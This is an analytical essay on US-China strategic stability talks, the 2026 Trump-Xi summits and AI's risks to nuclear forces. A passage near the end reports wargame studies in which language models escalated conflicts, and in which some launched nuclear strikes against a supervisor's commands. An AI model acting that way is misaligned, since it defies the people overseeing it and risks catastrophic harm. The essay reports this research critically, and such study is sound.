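The clearest case of a disagreement over definitions blocking official talks comes from 2017. In military talks that year, Zhu writes, Chinese officers proposed a dialogue on strategic stability that would include politics, economics, science and technology. The Americans wanted a narrower focus and rejected the proposal. China had earlier refused an American request to adopt the narrow definition for use in a dialogue.

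The first Trump administration then tried to bring China into three-way arms control with Russia. China objected that its arsenal was far smaller. *Engaging China to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, by McKeon and Melamed, quotes a July 2020 statement in which the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian called China's objection to the "so-called trilateral arms control negotiations" very clear. Agreeing on a definition of strategic stability would not have resolved that objection, because it was about the unequal size of the arsenals.

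President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping seemed to make more progress at a virtual summit in November 2021. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said they had agreed to "look to begin to carry forward discussion on strategic stability." Little followed, according to Zhao. Sullivan's wording was tentative, and it was the American account of the agreement.

Two years later officials did meet, for what China described as consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. The Americans asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to help reduce the risk of war. The talks reportedly made little progress, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The two governments held them even though they still had no shared definition of strategic stability.

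In July 2024 China suspended the talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The stated reason and the timing fit a political explanation. However, the officials had already gone eight months without meeting, and Washington had been selling arms to Taiwan for decades, including in November 2023. The arms sales may have been Beijing's real reason for stopping, a respectable excuse for leaving talks it found unrewarding, or quite possibly both.

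### How many warheads is too many?

Scholars from the two countries held a Track 2 session in Shanghai in March 2024, after the official meeting and before the suspension. It was their first in person since the pandemic. Liu Chong, a security specialist at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, took part and published his impressions in a Chinese magazine that September. Yuan introduces an English translation in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*.

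Liu writes that American scholars at earlier sessions had said the United States could accept being vulnerable to China, although it would not declare this openly. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar whom Liu doesn't name said the United States could accept that China might retaliate with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds, because that would be an "existential threat" like the one the Soviet Union had posed.

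Liu understandably took this as a new definition of mutual vulnerability. The theory that Chinese experts had learned from Western books includes no upper limit on retaliation, but the American scholar was proposing one that would apply only to China.

A rough calculation shows how low it was. Suppose an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of China's warheads. To be left with five, China would need 50 to begin with. It had about 500 in 2024, so 50 would have survived, and with the 1,000 that the Pentagon expects by 2030, 100 would. On these invented odds, the United States was offering to accept an arsenal one-tenth the size of the one China already had. (The calculation is generous to China, because it ignores missile defence and assumes that crews could use warheads now in storage.)

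The American scholar may not have changed his or her mind. When China had 100 or 200 warheads, an American could call vulnerability acceptable without specifying how much. As the arsenal grew, the unstated limit began to matter. Distinguishing between degrees of vulnerability is reasonable, since a country can survive as a country after losing a few cities but might not after being hit by hundreds of warheads.

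Liu argues that a larger Chinese force would make an American first strike less tempting without making a Chinese one more likely, so a United States with no plans to strike first should welcome it. If the United States resists, he suggests, it may want to keep the option of striking first, or of threatening to in a crisis. He suspects that Americans use "strategic stability" to mean preserving the present balance of forces, when it should mean accepting whatever reduces the incentive to strike first, even a larger Chinese arsenal.

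The first half of this argument is sound on the narrow view, but Liu leaves out another reason to resist, the stability–instability paradox. Americans who have never considered a first strike could still fear that a secure nuclear deterrent would make China bolder. That fear may not justify a ceiling of a few warheads, and China would be very unlikely to agree to one.

This is one participant's account of a private meeting, and Liu published it after Beijing had suspended the official talks. The American might remember the exchange differently, and no individual scholar speaks for Washington. Still, if Liu's report is roughly right, it is evidence against blaming the stalled talks on the difference between the narrow and broad views. Liu and the American were both discussing second strikes, which the narrow view covers, and they disagreed about how much retaliation was enough. Liu thinks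 the two countries need a shared framework for analysing such questions, and he points out that Washington and Moscow built one during the Cold War.

### From New START to Shenzhen

That older framework had weakened by 2026. New START had limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The second Trump administration called the treaty obsolete because it didn't include China, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

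Trump wanted a larger negotiation. Before the November summit, the State Department said that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and China's foreign minister had agreed on the importance of leaders' talks to advance "goals such as denuclearization," as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese FM had 'positive' call with Marco Rubio*. But Phoenix's *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应* (2026) reports that on 16 October China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called it unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage. She said China's forces were not remotely comparable in size with those of the United States and Russia.

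A month later, on 19 November, Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) commits the three presidents to "maintaining strategic stability and international security" but doesn't define strategic stability. The phrase appears in the opening paragraph, before points on reform of the United Nations, petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. The fourth and last point repeats that a nuclear war must never be fought, and announces three-way talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration gives no date or format for the talks and doesn't promise a treaty.

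All three could sign this without changing their plans. Mao Ning had said in July that China's nuclear forces were indispensable to global strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *外交部：中国核力量是慑止核战争不可或缺的力量* (2026). A government that believes this can promise to maintain stability while building more missiles.

There were two small signs of movement. Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building nuclear weapons, "They say, 'okay,'" but ask whether he will cut 2,000 of his own. That would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads and reduce its advantage over China from 6:1 to just under 3:1. Trump was paraphrasing, and he called deep cuts "a hard thing" for him to do, but if his account is accurate, China has at least said what it wants in return. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks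 in Shenzhen also left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

An omission from a short speech may not mean much. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax (2026), in *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*, that he understood China's position to be unchanged. He saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either between Moscow and Washington or among all three countries. He also said that nobody could consider nuclear risks apart from everything else that affects strategic stability, and that a purely nuclear approach was too narrow as new military technologies appeared. The Americans might once have counted on Moscow to support a purely nuclear agenda, but they probably can't now.

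A few days later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the work begun in Shenzhen, but that nobody had yet scheduled three-way consultations on nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков: Россия, Китай и США продолжат обсуждать снижение ядерных рисков*. Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, a favourable commentary, credits the summit with bringing China into a conversation about nuclear risks. It says the summit's place in history still depends on whether negotiators are appointed at the G20 in Miami in December and whether China raises its export quotas for refined fuel early in 2027.

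### Definitions, Taiwan or waiting?

Different definitions of strategic stability have made talks slower and more awkward, but 2017 is the only case in this record where they clearly stopped officials from starting. In other cases, experts worked around the problem over several years, and the officials who met in 2023 used a different title. Zhu thinks scholars should settle the definition before governments begin, but Santoro's history suggests that the two sides could begin first and come to understand each other's terms as they talked.

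Talks between Washington and Moscow have also broken down, even though the two governments had the 1990 statement, decades of practice and a working treaty. They held three rounds of a strategic stability dialogue under Biden, but Washington broke it off when Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia later suspended New START, and Putin said that earlier treaties belonged to a time of trust that had passed. A common vocabulary evidently doesn't protect talks from a serious political dispute. Because Washington also broke off talks over such a dispute, it is harder for Americans to treat China's suspension over Taiwan as peculiar, although an arms sale is a much smaller matter than an invasion.

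Taiwan is a believable reason for the break in 2024. Yuan attributes most interruptions of the dialogue to what China sees as American disregard for its fundamental interests, with Taiwan first among them. On the broad view of strategic stability, an arms sale to Taiwan itself undermines stability, so suspending nuclear talks over it is consistent. The definitions therefore matter indirectly, because they affect which disputes Beijing thinks should stop the talks, even when the two sides aren't arguing about definitions.

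But Taiwan doesn't explain all of China's refusals. Relations were warmer in 2026, when Trump and Xi met more than once. Chinese and American officials also quietly discussed American claims that China had resumed nuclear testing. Yet Mao Ning ruled out disarmament talks in October. Better relations seem to have made some conversations possible again, but they don't seem to have made China more willing to discuss numbers of nuclear weapons.

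China's interest in waiting explains that refusal better. A freeze today would fix the American advantage at about six to one, whereas a freeze at 1,000 Chinese warheads would fix it at under four to one. *核談判戰略較勁！華府強壓 北京以退為進* (2026), a column in Taiwan's United Daily News, argues that Beijing would lose most by negotiating cuts now, and that Xi therefore prefers to call for abolishing all nuclear weapons. The column describes a deadlock in which China won't discuss the size and pace of its build-up and the United States won't discuss a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

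China has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. It was saying so when its own forces were small and growing slowly, so it didn't invent the argument to protect its new silos. A country that doubts its ability to retaliate also has good reason, even on the narrow view, to fix that before accepting limits, so waiting isn't necessarily sinister. But China has never said how many warheads would be enough, and if it is also building for political respect, as Zhao believes, it may keep putting off limits.

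China's waiting also doesn't explain the interruptions that came from the American side, including the end of the laboratory exchanges, the change to the Monterey agenda and the suspension of the Track 1.5 series.

The European Council on Foreign Relations has proposed that China and the United States agree to notify each other before certain missile launches, and China's response would help to tell these explanations apart. The United States and Russia have a standing agreement of this kind, as do China and Russia, but China and the United States do not. In July 2026, according to the Taiwanese column, China gave Washington only two hours' notice before testing a submarine-launched missile, and the Americans complained. A notification agreement would not limit any weapons or require either country to define stability, so if China kept refusing one, distrust of Washington would be a likelier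 reason than waiting or differing definitions.

The Council also makes a much more ambitious suggestion, that all three countries voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed that number even if it loads every launcher it has. The limit would therefore barely constrain Beijing at present, though without inspections the other two countries might not trust the arrangement for long. If China rejected the limit even while relations were good, it would be much harder to dismiss the suspicion that Beijing was waiting to build more.

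## What did Trump and Xi adopt when they agreed on strategic stability in 2026?

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability," although the official nuclear talks that China had suspended in 2024 had not resumed. Each government published its own account. The American account devotes one sentence to the phrase and most of its length to trade. The Chinese account defines the phrase in four parts and attaches conditions about Taiwan and China's core interests.

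### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

The White House gave the American account in a fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It describes the new relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity" but explains neither word, and the same paragraph then covers Xi's next visit and the summits each country would host. The fact sheet calls two new boards for trade and investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement.

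Xi gave his own definition during the talks, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He added that the phrase was "not a slogan" and meant "actions in the same direction." His foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained its four components the next day, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026):

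- Cooperation should be the mainstay of the relationship, because neither economy can prosper without the other.
- Competition should stay within proper limits. The two countries should compete fairly and by the rules, each trying to outdo itself.
- Differences should be manageable. Both governments should keep their policies steady and honour their words, so that relations stop behaving "like a roller coaster."
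- Peace should be "expectable." For this, both sides must abide by the three joint communiqués and respect each other's social systems, core interests and right to development.

(The English wording varies. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump meeting charts course for constructive strategic stability in China-U.S. ties* has "moderate competition" and "promises of peace.")

The communiqués, issued between 1972 and 1982, set the terms on which Washington and Beijing established relations, including what the United States said about Taiwan. Wang started his list with Taiwan and respect, whereas an American arms controller who wanted to make peace more predictable would probably start with missiles that can survive an attack.

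| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the relationship | Fairness and reciprocity, undefined | Four components, each explained |
| Duration | None given | "The next three years and beyond" |
| Trade | Two boards, 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods | "Generally balanced and positive outcomes," with no purchase figures |
| Taiwan | Not mentioned | The most important issue between the two countries |
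| Nuclear weapons | Iran and North Korea | Iran |

The three-year period would run slightly past the end of Trump's term in January 2029, so Beijing presumably hopes his successor will inherit the formula.

Trump accepted the name of the relationship, but not necessarily the four components Xi used to define it. Wang introduced them with the words "This is how China understands it." In the Chinese readout, Trump replied only that he would strengthen communication and cooperation and handle differences properly. Neither account records him objecting.

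### How much of it is about nuclear weapons?

Trump and Xi adopted almost none of the military meaning of strategic stability. The Chinese readout of the talks doesn't contain the word "nuclear," and Wang used the word only when discussing Iran. The American fact sheet covers other countries' nuclear weapons but omits the thousands that the United States and China own. The Chinese readout comes closest to military stability when it calls for better use of existing channels, including those between the two armed forces.

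*Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump told journalists on the flight home that he had raised "denuclearization" with Xi and received "a very positive response." He added, "I don't want to say anybody committed." Wang's briefing doesn't mention arms control, and the White House fact sheet omits the exchange. Davenport writes that the new phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance. That overstates the military part, because neither published account discusses the military balance.

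China's official version of the formula closely matches the broadest of the three usages that Edward Warner listed in Omaha, peaceful and harmonious relations between states. Chinese scholars soon explained how it differs from the older idea. *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, from Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that translates Chinese commentary, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University as saying that the innovation lies in extending strategic stability from nuclear deterrence to "the overall structure of China–US relations." In Shen's version, the two countries must also prevent breaks in supply chains and technological cooperation. His colleague Wu Xinbo called the Cold War kind, in which each side deterred the other from attacking, "a kind of negative stability."

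The formula therefore came from the holist Chinese school rather than the reductionist one. The reductionists' concerns about missiles and interceptors would fit under "expectable peace," but no official mentioned them.

It is harder to say that the United States officially adopted any view. It agreed to a phrase that belongs to the broad view without saying what it means by it. The translation may have made this easier. In Chinese, "strategic stability" modifies "relationship," so the relationship is what is supposed to be stable. Reuters later used the English phrase "constructive, strategically stable relationship," which is clumsier but less likely to make an American arms controller think of missiles.

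The formula looks very much like the framework that, according to Zhao, Beijing wanted the two leaders to settle before their officials discussed nuclear weapons. If he is right, the formula should make nuclear talks easier. The presidents' November announcement of three-way talks on nuclear risks is slight evidence that it has. But those talks had no date, and in October China had again refused to discuss disarmament.

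### Whose formula is it?

In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity." In her account, Trump could advertise deals before the midterm elections, while Xi gained time and an American president's apparent acceptance of a Chinese framework. She writes, "Washington wants economic calm; Beijing wants political caution." The new trade board covers only "non-sensitive goods," which seems to leave advanced chips, AI and Taiwan outside its scope. The ambiguity stops being useful when one government has to decide whether a particular chip rule or arms sale is compatible with "strategic stability."

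The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* presents that moment as much more worrying. The Chinese Communist Party governs partly through *tifa*, fixed phrases that its leaders choose carefully and its officials repeat word for word. It also tries to get foreigners to repeat them. Most Americans would hear "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" as vague reassurance, but in China the phrase comes with Wang's explanation. Beijing could then call an arms sale to Taiwan a violation of something the White House had endorsed. The commentary predicts that threats and retaliation would accompany such accusations, which may reduce stability.

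It says the White House probably accepted the phrase thinking it was boilerplate. This was plausible in May, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated the phrase at a conference in Singapore on 30 May, and the White House used it again in September. By then there had been four months of public commentary on what Beijing meant by it, so American officials presumably knew. They may have thought that repeating it would do little harm.

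Nye (2026), in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, a note for the Jamestown Foundation, compares the formula with Beijing's earlier labels for the relationship. In 1997 it was a "constructive strategic partnership," and in 2011 a "cooperative partnership." In 2013 Xi proposed a "new type of major-country relations," which amounted to a claim of equal standing. The 2026 formula is the first to make stability the main idea, and it doesn't mention partnership or cooperation. Nye concludes that it downgrades the relationship and is a way to manage a rival. He notes that Beijing tends to use "constructive" and "stable" for troubled relationships. In October 2025 Xi told Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, that he wanted constructive and stable ties, and about a week later the two governments fell out over her remarks on Taiwan.

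In Nye's reading, stability means that the United States should not interfere while China builds up its economy and armed forces and pressures its neighbours. If Washington then imposes a tariff or sells weapons to Taiwan, Beijing can blame it for disrupting stability.

Nye makes a little too much of the absence of "cooperation" from the new title, since Xi still put it first among the four components. The German Marshall Fund reads the history of these labels differently and treats the new formula as an updated version of the 2013 one, which the Obama administration never accepted. The two readings are compatible because Xi asked for less in 2026 than in 2013, and this time an American president agreed.

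Chinese commentators welcomed the formula, but their comments tend to support the American suspicions. Wu said the arrangement "extends our period of strategic stability and wins time and space for our development." CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) similarly says that Beijing seems to want to prolong the trade truce, forestall new tariffs and export controls, and buy time. Since a Chinese admirer of the formula and an American think tank describe the same motive, they are probably right. The motive isn't sinister in itself, and the United States can also benefit from a period of calm, whatever China wants it for. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations* calls the mere fact that both sides agreed "notable and promising," but warns against reading too much into it.

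The Chinese reading would require more of Washington on Taiwan than on any other issue. Shen wrote that continued American arms sales and official contacts would create "serious strategic instability," and that keeping the peace does not mean maintaining "the divided status quo." Trump had said of Taiwan, "I'd like to see it stay the way it is." On Shen's reading, the United States could be destabilizing the relationship by trying to keep things as they are. Shen is a scholar and doesn't speak for the government, but Wang's explanation of the formula allows the same conclusion.

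Trump may have conceded more in an interview than in the fact sheet. He tied Taiwan arms sales to the state of the US-China relationship, so Beijing didn't need the formula to do it. A package of weapons for Taiwan worth $12 billion to $14 billion was waiting for Trump's signature. According to Davenport, Trump told Fox News on 15 May that he was holding it "in abeyance," that it "depends on China," and that it was "a very good negotiating chip." Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that policy on Taiwan had not changed.

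### Washington adds respect

The formula faced no hard test over the summer. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the Heritage Foundation (2026) described the summit as a "maintenance check" on the promises made in Beijing and noted that tensions since May had not led to a rupture. It listed "Constructive Strategic Stability" as a possible topic, so by then a conservative American think tank was using the phrase.

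This time both governments used the same wording, saying they would build the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity." The phrase is in the White House fact sheet quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and comes first in the Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

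It looks like an even trade. Fairness and reciprocity were in the American account in May but not in Xi's definition, while respect was what Wang had demanded in his explanation of lasting peace. Each side took the other's language. But Wang then defined all three words at a press briefing, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which is a "China Watch" supplement and not the newspaper's own reporting:

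- Respect covers sovereignty, territorial integrity, each country's social system and its core interests.
- Fairness means settling differences through consultation and "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage."
- Reciprocity means that the two countries are equals, that neither bullies the other, and that each side's concerns receive equal treatment.

Beijing accepted the American words "fairness" and "reciprocity" but gave them meanings that Washington had not proposed. The Trump administration uses them mostly to talk about trade. For example, the September fact sheet includes lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Wang's definition of fairness is much broader. If it applied to weapons, it would rule out the superiority that some supporters of Golden Dome want, and would seem to rule out a Chinese attempt at superiority too.

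One item in the September agreements fits, or nearly fits, the narrow view. After its eight points, the Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible." This would directly improve crisis stability as some Chinese researchers define it. It would help less by Schelling's standard, because a phone call might clear up a false alarm before anyone fires but doesn't change which side would gain by firing first. The list also includes an AI dialogue, which the White House calls a dialogue on "super intelligence."

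Xi told Trump at the White House that it was time to act on the formula. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), he repeated the four components and asked the United States to stick to "opposing" Taiwan independence.

### The phrase in Shenzhen

In Shenzhen, as in May, Xi talked about the doctrine while Trump talked about deals. Xi used the expanded formula as soon as Trump got off the plane on 18 November, and in their meeting the next day he called the new relationship an unprecedented, pioneering undertaking. Trump's opening remarks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, were about his "very special relationship" with Xi, the Strait of Hormuz, Iran and American farmers. He praised the Board of Trade for bringing "greater balance to a very lopsided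 relationship."

The Straits Times reports that Trump also assured Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were running their countries. That kind of stability depends on both men staying in office. In the narrow view, stability comes from arranging forces so that neither side has a reason to strike first, even after a change of president or a sudden quarrel.

On Taiwan, Xi said the United States should do the "right thing." Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That is an old American position, and weaker than the explicit opposition to independence Xi had asked for in September. After six months of shared vocabulary, Trump had apparently still not adopted the wording Beijing prefers, though the warnings about the formula mainly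 concerned how Beijing would use it later.

Xinhua reported that the presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, according to Reuters' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). The plan could be the first document to show what the two governments agree the formula requires. If it includes the military memorandum or advance notice of missile launches, the formula will gain some content in the narrow sense. If it lists only tariff cuts and exchange visits, the nuclear part will still have no more content than it had in May.

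Within one day, Xi used "strategic stability" to describe the whole relationship with Washington and also endorsed it in the three-way declaration with Putin, which deals partly with nuclear weapons. Anyone who cites the Shenzhen texts on strategic stability has to specify which one they mean.

### Does either government cite the formula against the other?

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, including chips they rent abroad. If the German Marshall Fund and Nye were right, Beijing should have called the rules a breach of constructive strategic stability.

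China came close to invoking the strategic stability formula when it objected to new US rules restricting its access to AI chips. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rules economic coercion and said they ran counter to "the common understandings reached by the two sides." The commerce ministry made the same complaint and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Neither ministry named the formula in the remarks these reports quote. The Chinese wording of Guo's answer, given in etnet's *美擬限制中國遠程使用先進AI芯片，中國外交部斥長臂管轄* (2026), doesn't include it either, and says that the rules depart from the consensus the two sides had reached.

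Guo's phrase "common understandings" could refer to the formula, the trade truce or the general spirit of the summits, and he didn't have to specify which. The formula is the first of the eight deliverables and understandings on China's September list, but the list also includes the results of the trade talks.

Chinese commentators were more specific. In Global Times, a state-run newspaper, the economist He Weiwen said that trade should advance alongside the relationship of strategic stability, and that the United States needed to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. Global Times also quoted Wu Xinbo as saying that the Taiwan question "bears directly on strategic stability." A commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, had said in May that proper competition should be more like a track race than a boxing match, and that nobody should seek an advantage by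 tying others' "hands and feet." Export controls on chips are an obvious example of what the writer meant.

American officials defended the rules on grounds of national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The rules are compatible with the American version of the agreement, because the Board of Trade deals with non-sensitive goods and advanced chips are highly sensitive. Beijing, however, sees the rules as an attack on China's right to development, which Wang had listed among the conditions for lasting peace, so they breach the Chinese version.

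The critics' prediction was about half right. Beijing did use the leaders' agreement to fault Washington, but in general terms and without the escalation that the German Marshall Fund feared. The summit went ahead three days later, and Xi continued to praise the relationship. The formula also didn't protect China from the rules. If CSIS is right that Beijing hoped to forestall export controls, Beijing got a longer trade truce, now due to expire on 10 January 2027, but not the US restraint on technology that it wanted.

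American officials don't seem to have cited "constructive strategic stability" against China, although they have had occasions to. On the narrow view, the short notice China gave of its missile test in July is a better example of destabilizing behaviour than a rule about renting chips. If American officials cited the phrase when objecting to the next such test, they would at least give it some nuclear content.

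## Where do both sides see AI as a danger to nuclear stability?

The formula that Trump and Xi adopted in 2026 has almost no military content, but Chinese and American researchers have written for years about what AI could do to nuclear forces. The narrow view applies directly, because AI could give a government more reason to strike first or build more missiles. Researchers worry mainly about AI that interprets warnings and advises commanders, AI that finds hidden missiles and submarines, and AI that helps hackers get into nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, communications and procedures a government uses to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons).

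### Warnings and advice from machines

Nuclear forces have relied on some automation for decades. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe the older kind, in which engineers write if-then rules that the computer follows. It works well in predictable settings but often badly in unfamiliar ones. Newer systems learn from data. In 2019 the three researchers considered these systems too easy to fool for nuclear operations and expected cautious government bureaucracies to adopt them late.

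Used well, automation could make a crisis safer. Suppose enemy missiles need 30 minutes to arrive, and analysts need ten of those minutes to confirm the attack. If software can confirm it in one, the president has nine more minutes to think. Software might also help get an order through a damaged communications network. This matters especially to China, which has promised not to use nuclear weapons first and so may have to send its order after being struck.

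But a government could instead use the nine minutes to launch on warning, which becomes more practical if it can confirm an attack quickly. The Pentagon already thinks China intends to do that. A military that used to wait for the first explosion might then fire because a computer had classified a signal as a missile. If the other side's forces are also operating at machine speed, the time saved could disappear.

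Errors are the other danger. A learning system needs examples, but there are none of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to rely on tests and simulations. Real attacks are also so rare that most alarms from even a very good system would be false. If a system wrongly reported an attack once every 20 years, and a real attack came once every 1,000 years, there would be 50 false alarms for every true one, so any given alarm would be about 98 percent likely to be false. Yet the officer on duty may have seen the system get it right every day for a decade. Horowitz and his colleagues worry about automation bias, in which people surrender their own judgement to a machine.

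American plans have brought AI closer to nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon strategy for connecting all its forces through one command network. AI is central to the part that sorts and interprets incoming information, and one of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications. AI might therefore have shaped an American commander's understanding of a crisis before anyone raised a nuclear option, even though it wouldn't be in charge of nuclear weapons.

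*AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) finds both governments opaque about AI's role in nuclear command, so it is hard to tell how far either country has gone. The Pentagon itself may not know exactly how far it has got. In 2025, congressional auditors were still recommending that it develop a way to measure progress on a version of the network that includes allies.

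Researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions themselves. Fujimoto and Benz summarise a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five off-the-shelf models played military or foreign-policy officials who could negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons in a simulated world. All five showed some escalation, sometimes suddenly, though they chose peaceful actions more often and nuclear ones rarely. In a later test of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning didn't remove the problem. Jiang's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear use in 95 percent of simulated crises.

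Results that range from "rarely" to 95 percent suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how the researchers set up the game. They are weak evidence about real launches, because a model in a simulation controls no real weapons and nobody has shown that either government plans to let a model decide whether to launch. They are more relevant to advice, because a model that tends to escalate could put the more aggressive options at the top of a list that a tired official reads.

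### Finding the missiles

AI that tracks missiles threatens second-strike capability more directly, because mobile missiles survive by hiding. Horowitz and colleagues note that machine learning could, in principle, help a country find and track mobile launchers and submarines by sifting large amounts of data.

In the invented example of 200 Chinese missiles and 44 American interceptors, a first strike that destroys 90 percent of the missiles leaves 20, and the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about 99.7 percent. If better tracking raises the share destroyed to 99 percent and nothing else changes, only two missiles survive. The United States can then fire four interceptors at each, and the chance that at least one warhead gets through falls to about 12 percent.

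| Share destroyed on the ground | Missiles surviving | Interceptors per warhead | Chance at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 99.7% |
| 95% | 10 | 4 | 48% |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 12% |

China had the same 12 percent chance in the earlier example, where it started with 20 missiles and lost 90 percent of them. Better tracking would therefore cancel out a tenfold build-up. China would need 2,000 missiles to have 20 survivors again.

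Improvements in tracking are also hard to observe from outside, because changes to American software don't show up in commercial satellite images the way China's new silos did. A Chinese planner who can't tell whether the United States would destroy 90 percent of the missiles or 99 percent will probably plan for 99 percent.

The same improvement would worry Washington much less. Destroying 99 percent of China's roughly 620 warheads would leave six, while somehow destroying 99 percent of the 3,700 American ones would leave 37, and China has no comparable missile shield to stop them. Both countries can use AI to look for missiles. The United States has enough warheads to destroy most of what it might find, but China has too few to attempt such an attack, especially with some American missiles at sea.

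Whether AI could ever make tracking this good is uncertain. Horowitz and colleagues point to the real-time requirements of a disarming strike, since the attacker has to keep track of every launcher until the weapons arrive. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead takes 30 minutes to reach it. By then, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys any launcher within five kilometres, the attacker needs at least 16 warheads to cover that area, and 3,200 to cover 200 launchers. (These numbers are also invented. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which helps the attacker, but they can also hide in tunnels, which doesn't.)

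A defender could also try to fool the software. Horowitz and colleagues explain that false data designed to fool a neural network can make it misidentify an object with high confidence, and they knew of no complete solution. China could perhaps design decoys against American algorithms, as it does against American interceptors.

These doubts date from 2019, and AI has improved a lot since. That probably weakens the doubts about analysing images more than the doubts about collecting them, because a better model doesn't put another satellite over the right road at the right moment. According to the Chinese experts Li Bin surveyed, the United States is working on collection too. But holding nearly all launchers at risk at once is much harder than finding many more of them than before, and the public evidence doesn't show that anyone can do it.

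An American president would need great confidence in the tracking to order a first strike, but even some doubt about whether the missiles can still hide is enough to worry a Chinese planner. Horowitz and colleagues therefore think AI is more likely to be *seen* to improve attacks on nuclear forces than to actually improve them. Jiang similarly warns against overestimating or underestimating the other side's AI. He mentions experts who believe AI favours the attacker so heavily that a quick strike on leaders could paralyse all retaliation. If leaders in both capitals believed that, they would have a reason to strike first even if the belief was wrong.

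There are fewer submarines to target, and each one carries several missiles. A country could use autonomous vessels to shadow them in peacetime or attack them in a war. A Chinese captain who found one following his submarine during a crisis wouldn't know whether it was there to shadow the submarine or attack it.

Better American tracking might also push China towards riskier automation. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate, the more attractive autonomous systems will look, even if they are dangerous. Such a country might automate parts of its launch procedure, or threaten to. It might also put nuclear weapons on unmanned aircraft or underwater vehicles, which could go out of control or be hacked. An American programme meant to limit the damage from a Chinese attack could therefore make an accidental attack more likely.

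### Breaking into command systems

Missiles that survive an attack are useless if the order to fire never reaches them. In the example with 20 survivors, suppose a cyberattack keeps the order from reaching half the crews. The United States then has to stop ten warheads instead of 20, so it can fire four interceptors at each, and the chance that at least one warhead gets through falls from 99.7 to 48 percent.

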